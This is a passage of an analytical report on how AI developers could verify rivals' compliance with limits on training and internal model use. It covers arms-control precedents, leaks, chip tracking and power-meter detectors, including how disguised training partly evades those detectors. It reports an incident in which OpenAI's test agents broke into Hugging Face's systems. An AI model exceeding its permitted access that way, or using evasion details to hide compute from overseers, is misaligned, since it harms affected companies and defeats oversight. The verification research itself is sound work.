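The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but could not verify it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible for years.

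Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. By then the Soviet Union and Russia had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for about 17 years. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheats and expose secrets about biological defence and the drug industry.

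### Why thorough inspection can defeat itself

That objection is an instance of a more general problem. Inspectors who look hard enough to find forbidden weapons will probably also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that without this problem, fear of secret cheating could not explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state could always let the other side inspect.

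In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the monitor notices it with probability $\tau$. The attempt costs $k$, and success is worth $G$ more than getting caught and punished. The agreement creates a surplus $S$, since it saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to the whole of this surplus as a reward for compliance. With a discount factor $\delta$, secret cheating does not pay if

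$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, either because the monitor notices or because the new weapons become known. The right side is the expected gain from trying. The faster a cheat can succeed, the larger the share of failed attempts the monitor must notice. If $k$ is negligible and $G$ is three times $S$, that share is at least 22% when $\lambda$ is 10%, and at least 50% when $\lambda$ is 20%.

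But the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a conflict. With enough access, it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, so the other state has reason to refuse that much. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating and still safe to give. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

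In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that concealed his weapons programmes. The same office protected his life, and the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, which American officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war.

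Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, since spies and journalists could easily see a battleship under construction. They never managed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept the same from the Soviet Union. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At the missile plant, they used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The sensor might have missed some violations, but both governments considered it good enough. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections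 mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block arms control agreements because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to reassure them. They are replying to historians, who have often blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Their argument is supported by their cases, which cover arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But a handful of cases is too few to establish how often such refusals were decisive elsewhere.

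Companies that let rivals inspect their operations also risk exposing trade secrets. ADM, an American member of the lysine cartel, once invited its rivals to tour its plant to convince them of how much it could produce. A visitor from Ajinomoto tried to take home a sample of the microbe that made ADM's lysine. An AI company that opened its systems to a competitor would similarly worry about losing its model weights and training methods.

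Coe and Vaynman suggest giving the access to a third party that reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's activities in Iraq show that this is a lot to ask.

### What carries over to AI

Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to need more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce, possible at many sites or similar to something legitimate. Training a frontier model and using a finished one differ considerably on these measures.

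| Forbidden activity | Where it happens | How it differs from permitted activity | Can the cheat copy the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a battleship | A shipyard, over several years | Anyone nearby can see the difference | No |
| Enriching uranium for a bomb | Usually a large plant | Inspectors can measure the enrichment | No |
| Growing a biological weapon | A laboratory or drug factory | Often only in its purpose | Yes, because microbes multiply |
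| Training a frontier model | One or more large data centres | Much the same chips do permitted training | Yes, once training ends |
| Using a finished model for research | Any suitable cluster the company can reach | Very little, since it looks like testing or ordinary work | Yes, easily |

Training is therefore somewhat like enriching uranium, because a large run needs a lot of specialised equipment in a few places. Using a finished model is more like making biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar distinction within nuclear arms control. They think a ban on producing bomb material, which takes large plants and a long time, is easier to verify than a ban on turning existing material into bombs, which a country could do quickly at many military bases.

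Copying undermines two of the methods that worked for weapons. INF inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and know that it would never fly, but a company could delete a model in front of an inspector and keep another copy. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that leaves a plant is missing from its stock, but copying a model's weights removes nothing. Computing time is more like plutonium, since a chip that spends an hour on one job cannot give all of that hour to another, so an inspector could try to account for chip-hours instead of models. But running a finished model may take so small a share of a company's computing that accounting errors would hide it, a problem large plutonium plants also face.

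Dual use is at least as difficult a problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. An AI company's business is the civilian use, so the company could not stop running large models for a year, as a country might stop building battleships, without losing its customers.

AI companies have some advantages over the superpowers. They don't have to fear that an inspector is picking bombing targets, and two companies in the same country can sign contracts that a court will enforce. Their employees also change jobs far more freely than Soviet microbiologists could. That may matter a good deal, because insiders exposed the organic peroxides cartel and the Soviet programme, and most of Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But these insiders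 came forward only after years of violations, which would be far too late for an AI developer's rivals.

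## What can a firm see of a rival's unreleased models from outside?

A developer with no inspectors can still learn about its rivals from what they sell, what they publish and what goes wrong. These signals are easy to collect, but nearly all depend on the rival's choices or mistakes.

### Releases and anonymous trials

A release shows that a model exists and, because testing takes time, that it existed some time earlier, though how much earlier is hard to tell. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results and credited them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026) noted that day. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, so a rival that watched only OpenAI's product releases would have learned of the model at least a month after OpenAI had a working version.

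A long gap between releases is weak evidence that a company is withholding a dangerous model. The company may instead be repairing a disappointing one or waiting for chips, and all three look the same to outsiders.

Product names can mislead too. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to a few trusted partners. A rival that counted names would count two models, and if it tested Fable 5 for hacking ability, it would underestimate the underlying model.

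Developers sometimes test a model in public before announcing it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of two unnamed models, companies can enter unreleased models under invented names. In spring 2024, strong new models with names like "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" prompted speculation. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, one of its researchers confirmed that it was the model entered under that name. Such an entry may give rivals a few weeks' warning, but a developer that wants to hide a model can keep it off the site. Rivals can also easily misjudge who made an entry, because models trained on another company's output tend to sound like that company's models.

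### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Anyone with an account can send a rival's public model the same questions every day and watch for changes in the answers. This could reveal a change to the product within hours, but the cause may not be a new model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT can include instructions and safety filters that are absent from OpenAI's programming interface, or API.

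Their report covers half of an exchange in which the two companies tested each other's models with permission. In June and early July 2025, each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models through the public API. Each also relaxed some filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent built on Claude staged thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude Opus 4 graded them. The main misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with bombs, drugs and spyware. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattering users or agreeing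 with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's requests conflicted with them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed that the comparisons were exact, because each knew its own models far better.

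Anthropic and OpenAI each learned from the exchange about faults in models the other was already selling. The exchange did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, after the tests but before the results came out. OpenAI was almost certainly running some version of GPT-5 in-house while Anthropic tested the older models.

Even with OpenAI's public models, Anthropic could not run tests that needed a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model's interface. Anthropic also reported that its testing agent ran on a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4, which lacks the usual safeguards. OpenAI could not have discovered this variant by testing the Claude that customers use.

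The companies could extend such an exchange to unreleased models, but each would then be showing a competitor its best work. Governments have often refused arms inspections for the same reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a month of use before the leak

When a developer announces a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 24 February as the date when an early version became available to the company's staff. Anthropic first held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, something it had never done before. The date marks the start of widespread use, so a smaller group had probably run the model earlier.

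Outsiders learned of Mythos by accident 30 days later. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. The company's publishing software made uploads public by default. Among the files was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was its most powerful yet and far ahead of other models at hacking.

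Anthropic closed the store and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Rivals learned from the system card, published the same day, that internal use had begun 42 days earlier.

Leaked documents can be more candid than announcements because they weren't written for competitors to read. But this one was a draft of publicity material, so it may exaggerate the model's power. It also used two names, Mythos and Capybara, for what was apparently one model. Companies could also plant false leaks if they knew that rivals relied on them.

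The timing of a leak is mostly luck. If somebody at Anthropic had changed the setting, outsiders might have heard nothing until April. Days after that leak, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. We can't infer much from two leaks so close together about how often Anthropic will leak information in future, or how often a more careful company would.

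System cards are more reliable about dates, but they are published late and describe only models a company chooses to announce. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making the model generally available. A company might never publish a card for a model it keeps entirely in-house.

### OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth flow breaks down. OpenAI said that the model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it had begun to release five days earlier, and that the work had started on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit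 controversy* (2026). The model ran as 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

Rivals learned that OpenAI had a model stronger than its new flagship, and was using it for large-scale research, when OpenAI published the result about a week after the work began. Without that announcement, they would have had no obvious way to find out.

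In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model, so outsiders can't tell how much the model had changed since September. The company said it was working towards a release but gave no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

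Published results can show that a system has at least a certain level of ability. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a check can confirm that a theorem is true, but not who found the proof or how much help they had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about what a single agent did from a single prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The Navier–Stokes announcement also prompted questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the model benefited from that research, the proof makes it look more capable than it is.

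Companies can also be wrong about their own results. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains a list of these problems had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). A rival that believed the announcement would have overestimated GPT-5 and might have sped up its own development in response.

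OpenAI has often revealed internal models by announcing their results. In July 2025 it said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it had no plans to release anything similar for months (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes running an internal model on ten research problems. A company gains prestige by announcing that its model has proved a famous theorem, but it has much less reason to announce that the same model has improved the company's training code, which is the use that would worry a competitor most.

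### What employees know

An engineer who moves to a competitor knows which models the old employer was running, who used them and for what. Former staff are therefore one of the few outside sources that could show directly that a firm is using a model internally. But confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law limit what the engineer may say, and a new employer that presses for details may face legal action. Laws that protect people who report a danger to a regulator may not protect those who tell a competitor.

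Former employees' information also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left six months ago can describe the previous generation of models but can only guess at the current one. Former employees may also hold a grudge or exaggerate what they worked on.

Current employees also sometimes reveal useful information. After the Olympiad result, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek posted that it came from the same reinforcement learning system as the company's recent entry in a programming contest. He added that ChatGPT's new agent ran on an earlier version, The Decoder reported. Within days, rivals had a rough idea of how far OpenAI's internal work was ahead of its products, but they had to trust the word of someone with an interest in making OpenAI look good.

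### An intrusion that the victim noticed first

In July 2026 Hugging Face's monitoring software detected signs of an intruder. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and that it had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model had powered the agents, but thought it could have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

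The agents were those in OpenAI's cybersecurity test. The table mainly uses dates from OpenAI's technical report, as given in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The 20 July exchange about credentials comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents break in and spread through its systems | Staff do not know that their agents have reached Hugging Face |
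| 16 July | Discloses that it has detected and contained the attack | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | An internal alert flags suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked the stolen credentials | Asks Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in its investigation, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
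| 21 July | | Publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face took days to notice the intrusion. One agent had been in its system for about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own servers. Tracing them to a particular developer required OpenAI's records, and the public found out because OpenAI decided to disclose it.

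If a competitor had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models were involved, an honest spokesperson would probably have said no. A company that doesn't know what its own systems are doing can give false assurances without lying.

The first public description of the model responsible was misleading too. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The term "pre-release" suggested a product on its way to market, but a week later the company said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. A rival could have spent that week preparing for a launch that OpenAI had not planned.

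OpenAI began training the prototype in May or June, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders therefore found out about it between three weeks and three months later. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model. Outsiders later learned much more about its behaviour, partly because OpenAI let METR examine the agents' records.

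An incident like this exposes only models that misbehave where outsiders can see them. OpenAI has since tightened its test environments and restricted their internet access. These changes make another attack less likely, but they also make outsiders less likely to discover the next internal model this way.

### How much silence is worth

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly using a forbidden model. In any quarter, secret use has a 30% chance of producing a visible sign, such as a leak or a suspiciously good research result. If the rival is complying, there is still a 5% chance of a sign that looks the same.

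After a sign, the probability of secret use is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 60\%.$$

After a quarter with no sign, it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 16\%.$$

A sign of secret use triples the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating. A quarter without a sign barely changes the estimate, because a rival that was cheating would also show no sign in seven quarters out of ten. If a more careful cheater had only a 10% chance of showing a sign, a quarter without one would lower the estimate from 20% to about 19%.

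Even at 60%, an accusation could easily be mistaken. A second, independent sign would raise the figure to 90%, but a dozen news stories about one leaked file count as a single sign.

Signals this weak might still deter cheating. In the earlier game with 5% false alarms, restraint held if cheating set off an alarm at least 21% of the time, so 30% would be enough if each period lasted three months. That result assumed the cheating firm lost its lead once caught. If its lead made an open race worth more than about 1.4 per period to it, instead of 1, these signals would no longer deter it.

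Deterring a rival is easier than confirming that it has complied. If the developer initially puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 20%, it would need six quarters in a row with no sign of cheating to bring that estimate below 5%. By then, a cheating rival's models could handle tasks more than 20 times as long as they could at the start, based on Anthropic's figure of one doubling in task length every four months.

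Even that assumes that a rival complying today will keep complying. Suppose instead that a compliant rival has a 5% chance of starting secret use at the beginning of each quarter. A quiet quarter lowers the developer's estimate to 16%, and the chance of new cheating brings it back to almost 20%. However long the silence lasts, the developer would begin every quarter putting the chance of secret use at 19% or more. A developer can learn from outside signals that a system exists, but can rarely use them to confirm that nobody is using it.

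## What do chips, data centres and electricity use reveal?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a large building to house them and enough electricity for a small city. Even if a company keeps quiet about the model, people outside the company hold records of many of these resources.

| Record | Who holds it | What a checker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | How much equipment a site has, and when builders add more |
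| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments, often online | Planned buildings, generators and gas turbines |
| Electricity supply | The utility, or the company if it generates its own power | How much power the site draws |
| Chip sales | Chip makers and their customers | How many chips a company has bought |
| Cloud rental | The cloud provider and its customer | How many chips the customer rented, and for how long |
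| Power meter on site | An inspector, if the company agrees | How power use varies from second to second |
| Counters built into the chips | The operator | How hard each chip is working |

A competitor can get the images and many of the permits on its own. It has to estimate the rest, or obtain it with its rival's consent or through a government willing to demand the records.

### Estimating size from cooling fans

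Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses public evidence to estimate how much computing AI data centres can do. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images, and recognise it by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a water-flow figure in a permit.

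Dividing the power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives an estimate of the number of chips. For a recent Nvidia server, the total per chip is 1.74 times the power of the chip alone. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, is rated at 700 watts, so at the same ratio 200,000 of them would need about 244 MW. Cooling and other losses would bring the whole site to roughly 300 MW.

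Epoch calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It checks them against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. For example, Epoch's model at first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

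On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The sites it misses include many under 100 MW. Competitors can also buy private research. SemiAnalysis, for instance, sells companies a model based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

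These methods are good at showing who could train a very large model. Epoch AI's list of findings, *AI data centers*, includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Construction takes many months, so rivals also get some warning of new capacity.

Chips, data centres and electricity use reveal much less about how a company uses its computing capacity. Epoch AI notes in its definition of an AI data centre that a company may experiment on, train and sell models at the same site. Drone footage and thermal images can help show that a site is operating, but not which model it is running. Epoch sometimes cannot tell which company is using a site, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from larger firms under agreements that are often secret.

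### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave and follow them to their destination.

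Under the simplest version of the proposal, operators declare how many AI chips they own and where, and a regulator keeps a register. Inspectors visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits make it hard to remove chips between visits. All this is technically possible today, but companies and governments would have to let the inspectors in. The register would also start out missing many chips, because millions already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might find an undeclared site with more than 50,000 chips, but they don't want an agreement to depend on it.

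They assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. An American company would have fewer ways to hide a data centre, and its own government could demand its purchase records. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the Commerce Department keep track of sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing abroad. Neither measure would necessarily give a private competitor any information.

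Cloud providers have useful records because they bill developers for the chips they rent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for providers to identify their customers, keep records and verify what customers do. This is easier for training, which typically involves a large, identifiable customer and a long job, than for inference, where a provider may handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. A provider can see that a developer has rented 50,000 chips without knowing how the developer divides them between training, serving customers and internal use. Developers that own their data centres leave no such records with a cloud provider, and several of the big cloud companies have a conflict of interest because they build competing models.

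Governments have written their compute rules mainly for training. Ansari compared thresholds in the European Union, the United States and Britain, including a since-revoked American rule, and found that none placed any obligation on inference.

### Training a model and putting it to work

Some rough arithmetic shows how much this matters. Assume that a company has 200,000 H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and that training achieves 40% of that speed (40% utilisation). A training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP then takes

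$$\frac{5\times10^{26}}{200{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4} = 6.25\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 72\ \text{days}.$$

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster draws 300 megawatts. Outsiders can see a site of that size, and anyone with its electricity records could tell that the chips were busy for ten weeks.

Now suppose that the company finishes the model and sets 30,000 AI agents to work on its own research, each producing 50 tokens a second. Many modern models use only some of their weights for each token, so assume that this one has 100 billion "active" parameters, the weights it uses each time. Producing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, so assume 10% utilisation. The agents need

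$$\frac{30{,}000\times50\times2\times100\times10^{9}}{10^{15}\times0.1} = 3{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

That is 1.5% of the cluster, drawing 4.5 MW out of 300.

The agents also have to read instructions, code and the results of their experiments. If they read ten new tokens for every one they write, and the chips process this input at 40% utilisation because they can handle many tokens at once, reading takes another 7,500 chips. This brings the agents' total use to about 5% of the cluster and 16 MW. Long documents would raise these figures, and a smaller model would lower them.

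Either way, outsiders could not detect the agents. If Epoch's estimate for a 300 MW site were off by its error factor of 1.4, it could be as low as about 215 MW or as high as 420 MW. Even a perfect record of the site's monthly electricity use would not help much, because the agents' 4.5 MW could easily be mistaken for the effect of a change in the weather or in customer demand. The company could also run the agents on a different cluster from the one that trained the model, and 3,000 chips would need a site far smaller than the 100 MW ones that Epoch often misses.

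### What a meter can detect

A fast power meter can help show what chips are doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this cycle even when its speed changes. The detector needs only one meter on the site's power supply, taking at least two readings a second.

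On simulated data, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. It raised false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was mainly running inference, which would mean about three a day, so an inspector would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. Over a full day, the detector caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment, an operator using that disguise needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

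Those numbers are impressive for such a simple instrument, but they come from a computer model of a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of how power use varies during inference, and they have not checked it against a real site. Some permitted work, such as running a model on a large batch of questions, may use power in a similar rhythm to training. The detector is also designed for training in which the chips work in step.

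Sensors closer to the chips can collect more detail. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe to measure the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip, and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips, such as those for temperature and memory use. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised cases. Their method also works only if the operator cannot alter the readings.

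An inspector could instead estimate how much computing took place from the total energy used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), who built the rhythm detector, tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They found that in the worst case an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's rated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster and with less energy than others. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions the researchers considered, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%. On the imaginary cluster, that is equivalent to 11,800 chips, still about four times what 30,000 agents need to produce their output.

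### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference much harder to separate, because a model does inference when it attempts its practice tasks, even though the purpose is training.

Generating these attempts can take up most of the training run. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in each round of training. In the paper's own smaller test, with shorter answers, it took 49% to 58%. Developers generate the attempts with the same inference software they use to serve customers. When the tasks involve tools, the model alternates between acting and reading the results, much as a deployed agent does.

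In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, a single pool of chips generates attempts until it has enough for a batch, then switches to training. But developers increasingly run generation and training at the same time on separate chips, according to *ReFlow* (2026), a paper on making this process more efficient. An inspector who metered only the generating chips would probably conclude that the company was using a finished model.

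This ambiguity would cause trouble for almost any rule that treats training and use differently. If an agreement allowed companies to use a model but not to train it further, a company could describe training attempts as ordinary use. If it allowed training but banned internal use, the company could describe its agents' research as training attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two activities converge.

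Reinforcement learning still differs from running agents in that software must repeatedly send updated weights to the chips that generate output, whereas agents can use the same weights for weeks. Inspectors with access to network records might notice these transfers. They would still need to know what the company did with the agents' output, because the company could save it and train on it later.

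### Why compute limits weaken

A limit on compute becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. Three years after an agreement capped training runs at $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, a company could, without exceeding the cap, train a model that would have taken $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP when the agreement began.

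In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of progress to make dangerous training runs possible with less and less compute. Ansari adds that a company can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it runs the model, and gives the hypothetical example of an ability that requires $10^{26}$ FLOP of training but might then need only $10^{24}$. The Institute for Progress has since reported that Anthropic's models outperform people, given the same limited time, at a task that involves speeding up AI training, which suggests that AI systems may help to make compute limits obsolete. But the institute also notes that Epoch's independent tests had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. The parties to an agreement would have to revise any limit regularly, without knowing in advance how quickly it would become less effective.

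Spreading a training run across several sites also weakens a limit that inspectors enforce site by site. Scher and Thiergart expected advances in distributed training to let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on a large run. So far companies keep building bigger sites, and Epoch found that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This suggests that keeping chips together is still worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of what a cheating developer could do, because companies that face no limit have no reason to accept the drawbacks of spreading out. Reinforcement learning may already be easier to divide, since developers can put generation and training on separate groups of chips.

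Renting chips from several providers creates a similar problem, because each provider knows only its own part of the work. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that providers could detect a divided training run if each could recognise training on its own chips. The providers would also have to share what they found. Today, outsiders often cannot tell who is renting what.

### Combining meters with a full inventory

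Most of these weaknesses are much less serious if inspectors are allowed inside. If they had counted every AI chip a company owns or rents and installed meters at every declared site, the company could not run a hidden project on spare chips without leaving some chip-hours unexplained. To hide the project, it would need chips from outside the inventory, which are hard to get when a few factories make nearly all AI chips and inspectors track each one from the factory.

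In the accounting method Scher and Thiergart describe, the company declares what its chips did, and inspectors confirm a sample of the declared jobs by rerunning them in a data centre that both sides trust. The inspectors then check whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a violation. This can work well even if the accounts are imperfect. If inspectors could not explain 5% of the imaginary cluster's computing time, the company could have secretly used 10,000 chips, but training the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP model on them would take nearly four years.

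Those 10,000 chips could run about 100,000 agents, counting only output tokens. To rule out the original 30,000 agents, inspectors would need to account for more than 98.5% of the computing time. A small percentage error could hide a serious breach, as it could at a large plutonium plant.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. Each group could still answer text queries, but the groups could not efficiently share the data needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing the company's code. This is one of the more practical proposals for stopping training, though it could hinder permitted work with images and video. It would not stop agents, which mostly need to send and receive text.

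A full inventory with meters would be a large improvement on satellite images, and two companies could agree to it without waiting for new chips. But it would not detect one especially simple kind of cheating. A company that sells access to its models runs inference on thousands of chips all day, and could assign some of them to a withheld model for its own staff. The chip count would be right and the power readings would look normal. To detect the substitution, an inspector would need evidence of which model each chip was running, perhaps from a cryptographic proof or a record signed by the chip.

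## Can a developer prove what its computers ran without showing the model?

The most direct way to learn which model a chip ran is to look at the weights and logs, but few developers would show them to a competitor's inspector. Engineers and cryptographers are therefore developing ways to prove specific facts about a computation while keeping everything else secret.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of what a developer might prove in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*:

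- These chips ran only inference, not training.
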